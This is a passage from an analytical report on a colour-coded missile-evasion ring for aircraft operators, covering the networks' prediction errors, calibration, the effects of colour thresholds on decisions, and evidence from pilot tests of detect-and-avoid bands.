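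These conditions are a bad case. When one direction is much better than the rest, prediction errors rarely decide which looks safest, so the bias is small. Errors that all eight networks share, such as a wrong missile type, raise or lower the whole ring without favouring any one direction. The combining rule also biases predictions in the opposite direction. If three missiles are equally dangerous, the smallest of three noisy predictions will on average be too low, by the same 0.85 standard deviations as in Smith and Winkler's example. How far these effects cancel out depends on the networks' actual errors, which researchers could measure by simulating thousands of new engagements and comparing the predictions for the greenest segment with the simulated outcomes.

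### Miss distance or the chance of a hit

Some of these problems would go away if the networks predicted the probability of a hit. If the label is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the average label is the probability of a hit. In the case with two types of missile, a network trained on squared error would learn 0.4, and the operator would see a 40 per cent chance of a hit instead of a safe-looking 3 kilometres. Probabilities are also easier to combine. If three independent missiles each have a 20 per cent chance of hitting, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent.

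PoKER, the display model for the attacking pilot, shows a probability of this kind. Dantas and colleagues simulated ten million missile shots and recorded how close each missile came to its target. They used a model of the warhead to convert that distance into a probability that the target would be destroyed. They then trained a neural network to predict that probability from the conditions at launch.

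The attacker does not know how the target will react, so Dantas and colleagues asked military experts for a plausible range of reactions. Their simulated target tries to turn directly away, with a variation of about 5 per cent, after a delay of 15 to 30 seconds. The network's predictions were off by 2.33 percentage points on average. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was higher, at 7.20 points, because most predictions were very close but some were far off. Both figures measure the network's error against the simulator, so they don't measure how well the simulator matches real missiles.

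PoKER would need changes before a defender could use it. Dantas and colleagues assume that the target evades as well as it can, and they call the result conservative. It is conservative for the attacker, because the missile may do better than predicted. But it is optimistic for the target, because a crew that reacts late or turns the wrong way faces more danger than predicted.

A hit probability also leaves out how far the missile is likely to miss by. Two directions might both have a 2 per cent chance of a hit, with the missile typically passing at 300 metres in one and 6 kilometres in the other. If the missile is better than expected, the second direction leaves a much larger margin for error. Although the probability is the better measure of danger when the assumptions hold, the miss distance gives some idea of what happens when they do not.

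### What a calibrated interval guarantees

An interval is calibrated if it contains the true value at the rate given on its label. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build calibrated intervals. According to *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025), its intervals contain the true value at a chosen rate whatever the distribution of the data.

For the ring, the designers could simulate 1,000 new engagements and compare each prediction with the outcome. If the prediction was too high by more than 1.1 kilometres in only about 100 of them, the display could subtract 1.1 kilometres from every future prediction. The result would be a lower limit that holds about 90 per cent of the time. Each engagement would have to come from a separate run, because the hundred or so records from a single run share one outcome.

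Unlike sampling launch data, this method picks up the networks' own errors. But its guarantee applies only if future engagements resemble the ones used for calibration. If the calibration engagements came from the same simulator with the same assumed missile, the limit is calibrated only for that missile.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) points out that intervals can have the right coverage across groups as a whole and much lower coverage for a group that is far from the others. Suppose 95 per cent of engagements are easy and the limit holds in 93 per cent of them. It could then hold in only 33 per cent of the hard engagements and still reach 90 per cent overall. Designers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for groups they define in advance, such as short and long launch distances. *Valid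 Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) describes guarantees of this type. Separate calibration needs enough simulated cases in each group, and it does not protect groups that the designers did not define.

Choosing the greenest segment weakens the guarantee further. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary intervals for top-ranked options typically contain the true value less often than they should. The simplest correction is to make each limit stricter. If each of eight directions has a limit that holds 98.75 per cent of the time, all eight limits will hold together at least 90 per cent of the time.

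*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) tested corrected 90 per cent intervals on 2,000 simulated datasets. The intervals contained the true value more than 90 per cent of the time overall, and with very high probability when the procedure had picked the best option. When it had picked the wrong one, they contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time. For the ring, this means that even a corrected limit on the greenest segment could be least reliable when another direction would have been better.

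Bakshi and colleagues offer intervals that hold for whichever option is chosen. Their method adds a little randomness to the choice, so it occasionally picks an option other than the top-scoring one. In their comparison, an older method without this step gave intervals almost six times as long. A small loss in the quality of the choice may be acceptable when ranking treatments for further trials, but it would be harder to justify when an operator is responding to an incoming missile.

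### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Since no interval covers situations unlike the calibration data, a display would also need a way to detect them. The simplest way is to check whether each input falls within its range in the training data. A check for launches from beyond 80 kilometres would have flagged the six-missile case. Range checks would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as an aircraft that flies south for 40 seconds before turning north.

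Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much they disagree. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) tested this on a problem with a similar structure, using neural networks in place of a slow simulator of fusion reactor physics. Disagreement among five networks grew as the inputs moved away from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Larger disagreement also went with larger errors on the test set. But uncertainty intervals based on this disagreement leave out any error in the simulator itself, because networks trained on the same wrong physics can agree perfectly.

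*Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) reports a more mixed result from a test on car radar. The uncertainty of the angle estimates stayed between about 4 and 10 degrees for familiar targets and rose as high as 80 degrees for unfamiliar ones. But the sharp rise appeared in only about half of the unfamiliar cases, so a warning based on it could miss many of the others.

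*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such misses are unavoidable with the usual methods. These methods measure whether a network is uncertain, or whether its internal features look unusual, but neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them. In the paper's tests with 14 image models, detectors set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

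Li and colleagues also object to relying on disagreement between networks, because more training data makes the networks agree more but does not eliminate unfamiliar inputs. The ring's networks were each trained on 5.5 million records, so they might agree on many cases, including some they have no basis for predicting. But ten physical measurements are much easier to check than an image, and simple limits on them could work better than these results suggest.

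No check on those ten measurements can detect a better missile. If an enemy fires a new type from 60 kilometres away, at an ordinary speed and altitude, all ten inputs look normal. The networks may agree, and the display may show a narrow interval and a green segment. The operator would have to learn that the missile is new from another source, such as an intelligence report or a radio warning.

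## What changes when a number is shown as a colour

A predicted miss distance can take any value from zero to many kilometres, but a segment of the ring can be only one of a few colours. Someone has to decide which distances get which colour, and that decision can change what the operator sees even if every prediction is exact.

Scukins and colleagues chose miss distance because they consider it an intuitive measure of risk. But they give only two examples of the colour scale, green for 2 kilometres and red for 0.05 kilometres, and many different scales would fit both.

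### One prediction, three rings

The simplest scale has two thresholds. Distances below the lower threshold are red, those at or above the upper one are green, and the rest are orange. The table applies three such scales, all of which fit the published examples, to the same invented predictions. The strict scale has thresholds at 1 and 2 kilometres, the middle one at 0.5 and 1.5, and the lenient one at 0.1 and 0.5.

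| Direction | Predicted miss distance (km) | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | Red | Red | Red |
| North-east | 0.4 | Red | Red | Orange |
| East | 1.2 | Orange | Orange | Green |
| South-east | 1.8 | Orange | Green | Green |
| South | 2.3 | Green | Green | Green |
| South-west | 1.6 | Orange | Green | Green |
| West | 0.7 | Red | Orange | Green |
| North-west | 0.08 | Red | Red | Red |

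The operator sees one way out on the strict scale and five on the lenient scale. West is red on the strict scale and green on the lenient one, although the prediction is 700 metres on both.

Colour hides differences within a band. On the middle scale, south and south-west are both green, so an operator who prefers south-west for the sake of the mission gives up 700 metres of predicted distance without seeing it. Colour also hides trends, so on the strict scale a segment could stay green while its predicted distance fell from 9 kilometres to 2.1 over a minute, then turn orange a moment later.

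One way to choose a threshold is to find the point where the better decision changes. Suppose that losing the aircraft is ten times as bad as abandoning the mission. The operator should then turn away once the chance of a hit exceeds 10 per cent. Suppose also that a missile passing within 10 metres destroys the aircraft, and that the true distance varies around the predicted one with a standard deviation of 0.6 kilometres. If the errors are roughly normal, the chance of a hit reaches 10 per cent at a predicted distance of

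0.01 + 1.28 × 0.6 = 0.78 km

The 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 10 per cent of a normal distribution in one tail. If losing the aircraft is a hundred times as bad, perhaps because there is a pilot on board, the acceptable chance falls to 1 per cent, the multiplier becomes 2.33 and the threshold becomes 1.41 kilometres.

A fixed threshold therefore includes a judgement about how much the mission is worth, which Scukins and colleagues wanted to leave to the operator. A designer who sets the threshold at 1.41 kilometres has already made part of that judgement, and the operator cannot tell this from the colour.

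Green also implies a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable, which a distance does not. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* describes the convention in occupational safety, where green means that a risk is generally tolerable and red means that it is not. It recommends treating the colours as aids to a decision, although organisations often turn them into firm rules. An operator with a missile in the air has little time to treat a colour as an aid rather than a rule.

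### Flicker at a threshold

Close to a threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can change the colour on the screen. On the strict scale, 1,999 metres is orange and 2,001 metres is green, although the networks' errors are presumably much larger than 2 metres.

Predictions also shift a little from one update to the next as the launch estimates change. Suppose that each update has its own normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 metres. If p is the chance that an update falls below the threshold, the chance that two successive updates have different colours is

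2 × p × (1 − p)

For a prediction exactly on the threshold, p is one half, so the colour changes on half of all updates. At five updates a second, that is 2.5 changes a second. When the prediction is 100 metres above the threshold, the segment changes colour about once every 4.5 seconds, and at 200 metres, less than once in 50 minutes. Real errors tend to persist from one update to the next, so the flicker would probably be slower.

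Designers can suppress flicker with hysteresis, which uses one threshold when a prediction worsens and another when it improves. A segment might turn orange as soon as the prediction drops below 2 kilometres, but return to green only above 2.2. Any delay then prolongs a warning instead of postponing it. But a prediction of 2.1 kilometres could be either colour, depending on the segment's previous colour, so two neighbouring segments with identical predictions could look different.

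Suppressing flicker also removes some information. A segment that keeps switching between green and orange is annoying, but it shows that the prediction is close to the threshold between them. Without the flicker, a segment at 2.01 kilometres is the same steady green as one at 9 kilometres, so it looks just as safe.

### How thresholds affect choices

Experiments on categories suggest that jumps like these are difficult to ignore even when people can see the numbers, though an operator who knew the thresholds well might be able to.

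Wang (2024), in *The Categorization of Continuous Attributes*, asked 193 people to choose between a studio flat of 500 square feet, 4 miles from the city centre, and one of 400 square feet, 2 miles away. Every participant saw these figures. For one group, the rental website called a flat "large" above 450 square feet and "close" within 5 miles, so only the bigger flat had both labels. For the other group, the limits were 350 square feet and 3 miles, so only the nearer flat had both. In the first group, 61 per cent chose the bigger flat, compared with 29 per cent in the second.

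Wang's explanation is that a boundary makes values on either side seem further apart and values within a category seem closer together. The effect also appeared when people chose between real lotteries, and when they had been warned that the categories meant little.

An operator using the ring faces a similar choice when one direction is safer and another is better for the mission. The decision could depend on whether the riskier direction is orange or green, even though the designer might have placed the threshold a few hundred metres higher or lower. The operator is at a disadvantage compared with Wang's participants because the ring does not show the distances. However, Wang used words instead of colours and categorised both qualities, while the ring categorises only safety.

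Colours may add their own meanings. Wang describes an earlier field experiment in which people consumed fewer calories when traffic-light labels were added to calorie counts than when they saw the counts alone. Nobody had told them where the limits were, and they may have taken the colours to show how healthy the food was. Wang therefore does not attribute the change to the categories alone.

The closest test of coloured thresholds comes from risk matrices, which are grids with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Their cells often run from green to red. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists military risk assessments among their uses.

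*Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised studies that used two ways of colouring a risk matrix. Participants chose between risk reductions and stated how much they would pay for them. They tended to favour a reduction that moved a risk into another colour, even when it was not the better option. The effect appeared only, or more strongly, among those who were good with numbers.

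On the middle scale, where green starts at 1.5 kilometres, this would mean that an operator gives up part of the mission to get from 1.4 kilometres to 1.6, because the segment turns from orange to green. The same operator might not make the effort to get from 0.6 to 1.4, a gain four times as large, because both segments are orange. This differs from over-trust, since an operator who trusts the predictions exactly the right amount could still put the effort in the wrong place.

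The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Proto and colleagues call it preliminary, and they did not find the effect consistently when they examined risk reductions at different levels of impact. *Which risk should I fix?*, a poster by Sutherland and Protopopescu from the same Cambridge research centre, states the result without these reservations. It adds that highly numerate people are the most likely to use risk matrices, and the military operators who use the ring would also be highly numerate.

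Proto and colleagues suggest leaving colour out if the aim is to inform people without bias, but say colour might help if the aim is to persuade them to act at a set level of risk. The ring is meant to do both, by letting operators weigh danger against the mission and prompting them to turn away when the danger grows.

Bands of unequal width cause a further problem. In the matrices that Sutherland and colleagues tested, each likelihood category stood for a probability about five times that of the one below, but the standard grid gave the categories equal space. Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people using such a grid got 7 of 18 risk comparisons right, compared with 11 of 18 when the labels and cell sizes reflected the increasing steps between categories. On the middle scale, red covers half a kilometre, orange one kilometre, and green everything beyond, so a change from orange to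 green can mean a gain of 10 metres or 10 kilometres.

### More alarm and less trust

In an experiment that compared colours with numbers, people who saw colours thought the danger was greater. This is evidence against one obvious explanation for over-trust, that colours make danger look smaller than it is.

In *The Impact of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Understanding and Decision-Making* (Gulacsik, 2019), 489 students made decisions about 40 simulated storms. Each storm approached the participant's house in seven steps. At every step, the participant saw a new forecast, rated the chance that a tornado would hit the house, and chose to take shelter, stay put or wait. Participants lost 303 points for taking shelter at the first step, 447 for doing so at the last, and 1,500 for getting caught by a tornado. Those who ended with enough points earned cash.

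Five groups saw the same tornado probabilities in different formats. One group saw the official American terms, "watch" when tornadoes are possible and "warning" when one is imminent. Another saw a green bar for a chance of up to 12 per cent, yellow for 13 to 24 and orange for 25 to 40. The other three saw a percentage, a range of percentages, or a range with the coloured bar.

| Format | Average overestimate of likelihood (percentage points) | Average loss compared with the best decision (points) |
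|---|---|---|
| Watch or warning | 21.9 | 6.7 |
| Colour | 21.9 | 5.8 |
| Colour and range | 15.2 | 5.4 |
| Range | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Percentage | 5.7 | 4.1 |

Adding the coloured bar to a range raised the average overestimate from 8.9 points to 15.2, even though these participants saw the same numbers. This is the best evidence in the study that colour itself distorts understanding. The comparison between colour alone and a percentage is less clear, because people shown words did just as badly as people shown colours. Both groups probably did badly partly because they didn't know which probabilities the three categories covered.

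Gulacsik suggests that they may have assumed each category covered a third of the scale from impossible to certain. That assumption would have produced large overestimates, because the true chance never exceeded 40 per cent until the storm arrived. An operator trained on the ring would know its thresholds and might make a much smaller error.

Green did not give people a false sense of safety either. The thesis reports that people overestimated the danger in the green band by about 10 points on average. It also reports that their average rating was 29 per cent, when the true chance was at most 12, which is an overestimate of at least 17 points. At least one set of figures must be wrong, because subtracting the overestimate from the rating leaves a true chance of about 19 per cent in every band. But both sets show that people who saw green overestimated the danger.

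Participants who saw colours also trusted the forecasts less. After learning how each storm ended, they rated their trust at 43 out of 100 on average, compared with 50 for those who saw a percentage. They took shelter in 36 per cent of storms, compared with 26 per cent for the percentage group, although this difference was not statistically significant. Gulacsik argues that the colours prompted people to take shelter unnecessarily and that these false alarms reduced their trust.

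The later journal version, *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), states that colour led to more overestimation than any other format. In the thesis, the averages for colour and the official words are practically the same.

The students did not simply obey the colours. Gulacsik had set the thresholds where the best decision changed, so taking shelter on orange, waiting on yellow and staying put on green would have given excellent results. Nobody told the students this, and those who saw the colours did no better than those who saw the official words.

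The result does not rule out over-trust in the ring. A storm forecast shows one colour at a time, but a ring can show a green segment next to seven red ones, and the contrast may make green look much more reassuring. The forecasts were also correct by design, because the computer moved each storm according to the stated probabilities. The study could therefore test only whether people misread sound forecasts, so it leaves open whether they would follow a bad one.

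To show that colour causes over-trust, an experiment would have to present the same wrong prediction to some people as a colour and to others as a number, and find that those who saw the colour followed it more often. Pilots have tested green and red bands for choosing a heading. That task is closer to the ring's than sheltering from a storm is, but comparing colours with other colours could not show whether people over-trust a colour more than a number.

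### Likelihood, severity and distance

Gulacsik's participants also treated the colours, which showed likelihood, as a sign of severity. Participants were told that all the tornadoes would have winds of 90 to 112 miles per hour, so the expected damage should have stayed the same. But they tended to rate the damage as worse when the colour was warmer. The average correlation between their ratings of likelihood and severity was 0.79 with colour and 0.58 with a percentage. Severity ratings also varied more in the colour format than in any other.

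Professionals can mix up likelihood and severity as well. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia. The forecasters read scenarios that gave the likelihood of an impact as a number, and placed a warning on a matrix coloured from green to red. They tended to choose a higher likelihood category for severe impacts than for minor ones, even when the stated likelihood was the same.

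In the main study, the pattern was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. In a pilot study, it appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. Experience with risk matrices made no difference. Everyone used a coloured matrix, so the studies cannot show whether colour contributed to the pattern.

Liefgreen and colleagues think that forecasters tend to give higher likelihoods because underestimating a severe event has worse consequences than overestimating it. The ring's designers might do the same by starting the red band at a distance that is almost certainly harmless. That could be a sensible safety margin, but only if operators know about it. Otherwise they may see red segments turn out harmless and start treating red as less dangerous than intended.

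With the ring, operators are likely to confuse miss distance, the chance of a hit and confidence in the prediction. On the strict scale, a segment with a predicted miss of 800 metres is red even if the prediction is accurate to within 50 metres, so the missile would pass harmlessly. Another segment could be green because its predicted distance is the average of a hit and a wide miss. An operator who reads the colours as chances of survival would wrongly think the green segment was safer.

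### Red as a psychological signal

Some psychologists have suggested that colours such as red affect thinking independently of what people have learned about a particular display. If so, the ring's colours could influence an operator even after good training.

The evidence on how colour affects task performance is inconsistent. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 299 reports of experiments that varied colour in tasks with an emotional element. Grouping reports that shared data left 294 sets of studies. Of these, 210 contained both detected effects and null results, and another 37 contained mixed or opposing effects. The studies differed too much to calculate an average effect. Tang and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not establish a general benefit or harm to performance for any named colour.

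Many of the experiments could not separate the effect of redness from that of other properties. Only 56 of the 294 sets reported exact colour coordinates, and only 23 examined luminance. If a red warning attracts attention faster than a green one, this may be because it stands out more against its background. The same would apply to a ring drawn over a map.

A null result does not prove that an effect is zero, and the review did not rate the quality of the studies. The review also provides little evidence about trained operators. An operator who has learned that red means a predicted hit has good reason to react to red, whether or not the colour has any effect of its own.

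The colour associations people learn outside the cockpit also vary. Chinese stock markets, for example, show rising prices in red. Jiang and Zhang (2021), in *Red and Risk Preferences*, compared how red and green affect attitudes to risk in the United States and China, and found that the effects depended on culture.

Gulacsik's review of earlier research found that people usually rank red as the most dangerous colour but agree much less about the others. In one study, people did not distinguish yellow from orange. In another, they rated yellow as more hazardous than orange, and in a third, Chinese participants ranked orange above red. The US Department of Homeland Security used a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism until 2011, but in a 2004 study 57.8 per cent of participants ranked its colours in a different order from the official one. A few minutes of training would probably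 teach the ring's operators the order, but using both yellow and orange in a display makes the order easier to get wrong.

### Red for danger and red for hostile

Operators already know several conflicting colour codes from their other displays. MIL-STD-1472, the US military's standard for designing equipment around its users, uses green for a satisfactory condition in which it is all right to proceed. Yellow means a marginal condition, and red means a failure or another state that requires corrective action. The ring mostly fits this scheme.

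This use of red fits the rules for cockpit alerts less well. For large civil aircraft, US regulations reserve red for warnings that need an immediate response, and amber or yellow for cautions that need immediate awareness and a later response. They also restrict other uses of these colours on the flight deck so that real alerts remain noticeable. These rules do not govern a drone operator's station, but the reasoning still applies. A northern segment could stay red for two minutes while the aircraft flies safely south. The red then means "do not go there" and requires no action. An operator who has been ignoring red segments may be slower to notice a red alert elsewhere on the screen.

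MIL-STD-2525, the US standard for military map symbols, shows hostile forces in red, friendly ones in blue, neutral ones in green and unknown ones in yellow. A colour-coded ring showing a predicted outcome on the same map would give three of those colours a second meaning.

In the three-missile case, the red segment points roughly towards the launches, so the two meanings of red agree and an operator could start to treat them as one. But in the six-missile case, the operator would see green segments pointing at red symbols. A segment could also be red in a direction with no hostile aircraft, because a missile from elsewhere would catch the F-16 there. An operator who took the colour to mark the enemy's position would then be wrong about where the enemy is.

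The map standard marks a hostile symbol with a diamond-shaped frame as well as a colour, but the ring shows danger by colour alone. This is a problem for people with red-green colour-vision deficiency, because green, orange and red are among the colours they find hardest to tell apart. The deficiency affects about one in twelve men and one in 200 women of European descent. Air forces test the colour vision of their pilots, but the requirements vary, and other people may also have to read the display. Designers often avoid the problem by replacing green with blue, but blue already means friendly on a military map.

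### Speed and search

The main argument for colour is that people can find it quickly. In 1980 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade showed that adding more items to a display barely increases the time people need to spot one with a unique colour. An operator can therefore find the only green segment at a glance. If the display showed eight printed distances instead, the operator would have to read and compare them all to be sure of the largest.

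This advantage depends on the thresholds. On the strict scale in the table, the only green segment is the best direction, so the operator can identify it by colour alone. On the lenient scale, five segments are green, and colour does not help the operator choose among them.

Colour can also show a pattern across space. Gulacsik cites a 2014 study in which coloured tornado maps corrected people's mistaken belief that a tornado was most likely in the centre of the warned area. On the ring, which is also a spatial display, a block of green to the south shows that a small change of heading will not matter much. An operator would take longer to see this in a list of eight numbers.

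Numbers may slow people down, though the delay was small in the one relevant test. Gulacsik's participants who saw a single percentage made their final decision about 0.3 of a step later than was best, on average. Those who saw colours or a range showed no significant delay. None of them was under time pressure, so the gap could be larger for an operator who has to decide in seconds. When a missile will be in the air for minutes, a slightly slower but better-informed choice may be worth the delay.

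Gulacsik's results suggest that printing the distance inside each coloured segment, to offer both speed and precision, would help only partly. People who saw a range and a colour together still overestimated the danger more than those who saw the range alone.

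## Pilot tests of coloured manoeuvre bands in collision avoidance

Many pilots have flown simulators with a display much like the coloured ring. The pilot of an unmanned aircraft sits on the ground and cannot look out of a window for other traffic, so a *detect-and-avoid* system tracks nearby aircraft and helps the pilot stay away from them. Many of these systems draw a circle around the aircraft's symbol and colour the headings that would bring the aircraft too close to another. Engineers call the coloured arcs bands.

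Like the ring, the bands show how flying in each direction would turn out and leave the choice to the pilot. However, the danger comes from another aircraft flying its own route rather than from a missile.

### How a heading gets its colour

US rules require pilots to remain "well clear" of other aircraft but don't give a distance. A pilot in a cockpit can judge this by eye, but software needs numbers. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, used the definition that the developers of the US standards had agreed on. An aircraft loses well clear when three things are true at once:

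- The predicted horizontal miss distance is less than 4,000 feet (about 1.2 kilometres).
- The difference in altitude is less than 450 feet (about 140 metres).
- A measure of the time left, called modified tau, is less than 35 seconds.

The horizontal miss distance is how close the two aircraft would pass, seen from above, if both kept their present course and speed. It is the same kind of quantity as the ring's predicted miss distance, but it comes from extending each aircraft's path in a straight line instead of from a neural network.

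Modified tau is

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

where r is the present distance between the aircraft, c is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet. It approximates the time until the aircraft are within D of each other. If they are 24,000 feet apart and closing at 400 feet per second, τ is 58 seconds. At 15,000 feet it falls just below 35, so the aircraft can lose well clear while they are still more than 4 kilometres apart.

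Dividing the distance by the closing speed would give much the same answers in that case, but it fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a distance of 4,300 feet and a closing speed of 20 feet per second, it gives 215 seconds even though the aircraft are only 300 feet from the limit, while modified tau gives 29 seconds.

The software colours the bands by projecting both aircraft forward for each heading and checking whether they would lose well clear. Monk and Roberts tested a version at NASA in 2017, described in *Maintain and Regain Well Clear*, that coloured a heading red if the loss would come within 25 seconds and yellow if it would come in 25 to 55 seconds. Another set of bands did the same for altitudes. The bands' colours therefore show how soon a heading would lead to a loss of well clear, unlike the ring's colours, which show how close the missile would come.

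A common shortcut is to assume that the aircraft can change heading instantly. Mueller and colleagues warn that this can make a heading look free of conflict when it is not. An aircraft that turns at 2.5 degrees per second needs 36 seconds to turn 90 degrees, and it may lose well clear during the turn. The researchers recommend simulating the turn and colouring the heading by the worst moment of the whole manoeuvre. The ring's networks should not have this problem, because they were trained on simulations of whole manoeuvres.

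### Informing, suggesting and directing

An *informative* display shows where the traffic is and warns of conflicts, but leaves the pilot to work out what to do. *Suggestive guidance* shows which of several options are predicted to be safe. *Directive guidance* gives the pilot one manoeuvre to fly. *An Investigation of Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System* (Williams, Caddigan and Zingale, 2017) takes the last two terms from the US committee that wrote the detect-and-avoid standards. The bands are suggestive, and so is the coloured ring unless it also marks the safest direction.

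The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses similar colours and gives airline pilots instructions to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Red arcs on its scale mark the vertical speeds to avoid, and a green arc marks the range the pilot should fly. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one pilot climbs while the other descends. Theunissen, Schlössels and colleagues point out in *Analysis of DAA Alerting and Guidance using reconstructed trajectories* that TCAS chooses the manoeuvre, whereas bands leave that choice to the pilot.

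Green in TCAS is an instruction, while a green segment of the ring means only that the predicted miss distance is large. An operator used to TCAS could confuse the two. Of the 32 pilots Williams and colleagues tested, 27 had used TCAS.

Bands can also help before a warning is due. Theunissen and colleagues reconstructed eight collisions and near-collisions to see what a detect-and-avoid display would have shown. Near Moncks Corner, South Carolina, in July 2015, an F-16 was on course to pass more than a nautical mile from a small Cessna, but then turned left and hit it. A warning would have come less than 15 seconds before the collision, probably too late. But a yellow band would have appeared to the left of the F-16's course more than a minute before the turn, and later become red. A collision between another F-16 and a light aircraft in the Netherlands in 1999 followed the same pattern.

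Theunissen and colleagues think the display would probably have kept both F-16 pilots from turning left. They could not test this, and their reconstruction gave the software the position of the other aircraft, which a real sensor would first have had to detect. The pilots would also have had to look at the display while no alarm was sounding.

ACAS Xu, a newer system for unmanned aircraft, both suggests and directs manoeuvres. *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, by Smith, Rorie and colleagues, describes how it first shows yellow bands. If a collision becomes imminent, the bands turn red and a green wedge marks the heading to fly.

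The collision-avoidance software's method is closer to the ring's than straight-line projection is. Its designers built a probabilistic model of how encounters develop and computed in advance how good each action would be in each situation. In flight, the software looks up these ratings in tables and updates its advice every second. For turns, it colours up to 13 segments, each 15 degrees wide. The ring also relies on heavy computing done beforehand, but its networks estimate outcomes, while the software's tables rate actions.

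### Sixteen military pilots and four displays

An experiment by Mueller and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that bands help. Sixteen active-duty US military pilots, who averaged 1,100 hours on unmanned aircraft, each flew four simulated missions with a different display each time. The pilots had to notice when other aircraft came into conflict with theirs, agree a manoeuvre with an air traffic controller if there was time, and then return to their route. They also had to answer messages and work through checklists.

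All four displays showed the traffic and gave the same alerts. They differed in the guidance they added.

| Display | Guidance | Conflicts that ended in a loss of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | None | Just under 20% |
| Vector planner | An arrow that the pilot turned to test one heading at a time | About 10% |
| Stratway+ | Yellow bands over every heading to avoid | 6% |
| Omni Bands | Red, yellow and green bands | 4% |

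Both band displays were significantly better than information alone. The evidence that they beat the vector planner is weaker, because the difference was only marginally significant for Omni Bands and could easily be due to chance for Stratway+.

Even when the first alert came 70 to 80 seconds ahead, pilots whose display gave information but no guidance lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for the other three displays together. Some turned too little or returned to their route before it was clear.

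The vector planner and Omni Bands offered the same predictions, but pilots using the planner had to search for them. The planner is the better comparison for the ring's designers because it separates the value of a prediction from the value of seeing all the predictions at once. Pilots with bands could also watch a red area grow towards their current heading and were ready to act when the alert came. A ring that updates several times a second could give an operator similar early notice.

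These percentages count only the losses the researchers judged to be the pilot's responsibility. The researchers excluded cases where the other aircraft changed course so late that the pilot had 10 seconds or less to respond. This is reasonable for comparing displays, but the figures therefore do not measure how often bands keep aircraft apart when the other aircraft does something unexpected.

The same pilots rated the displays, and their ratings did not always match their performance. Monk and Roberts report in *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays* that 14 of the 16 pilots ranked Omni Bands first. The pilots rated the vector planner worse than no guidance for staying well clear, although they lost well clear about half as often with it. Their trust in the accuracy of the information did not differ significantly between displays. Similar trust may have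 been warranted, since all four displays used the same traffic data, but it means that the trust ratings could not explain why pilots did better with some displays than others.

### Errors that pilots can see

Half of the 16 pilots saw perfect traffic data, and the other half saw data with simulated sensor error. The error made no difference to how often pilots lost well clear. The errors were small and of a particular kind, so this result does not show that pilots can cope with wrong bands.

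Mueller and colleagues tuned the simulated sensor error so that aircraft jumped on the screen as they would with a real sensor. The average horizontal jump was 31 feet, compared with 54 feet in a flight test. They focused on these jumps because pilots can see them, whereas pilots cannot tell when an aircraft's displayed position is off by a constant amount. Errors that pilots cannot notice matter more for studying over-trust, and a wrong missile type would cause such errors in the ring.

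Even the small jumps caused false alerts. Some aircraft with no transponder to report their altitude passed 500 feet above or below, only 50 feet outside the limit, and their displayed altitude kept crossing it. Pilots sometimes moved out of the way of aircraft that were already far enough away. In peacetime this means a short detour, but an operator who reacted to every such flicker on the ring could lose the mission.

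### With and without green

Omni Bands marked safe headings in green, and some pilots complained that this cluttered the screen. Monk and Roberts therefore compared bands with and without green in a 2017 experiment with six military drone pilots and four commercial pilots. Half the pilots saw green over the safe headings, and the rest saw no colour there.

The pilots who saw green took 6.0 seconds on average to begin responding to an alert, compared with 5.0 seconds for those who did not. Monk and Roberts suggest that people may notice a band that appears on an empty circle faster than one that changes colour. The pilots with green then entered their manoeuvre 0.86 seconds faster, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Total response time did not differ significantly between the groups. Each group had one loss of well clear in the encounters that allowed enough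 time to avoid it.

The one-second difference is less certain than it appears from the statistics, because the more than 280 responses analysed came from only ten people, five in each group. One or two naturally slow pilots in the green group could have produced much of the difference.

The result still raises the question of whether the ring should show a colour in every direction, as it does now. Leaving safe directions blank would make a new danger stand out and avoid suggesting that the software has approved a direction. But a blank segment could also mean that the software has not checked that direction. The NASA display had this ambiguity. Without green, the safe headings looked the same as the quarter of the circle behind the aircraft, which the software did not check.

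The experiment also tested what to show when no heading is safe. In about half of the planned conflicts, another aircraft blundered into the pilot's path so suddenly that a loss of well clear was unavoidable. The bands then turned completely red, as the ring does in the four-missile case, but unlike the ring, the display also recommended the turn, climb or descent that would give the most separation. It showed a green wedge covering a range of headings or altitudes half of the time, and a green arrow that left the size of the manoeuvre to the pilot the other half.

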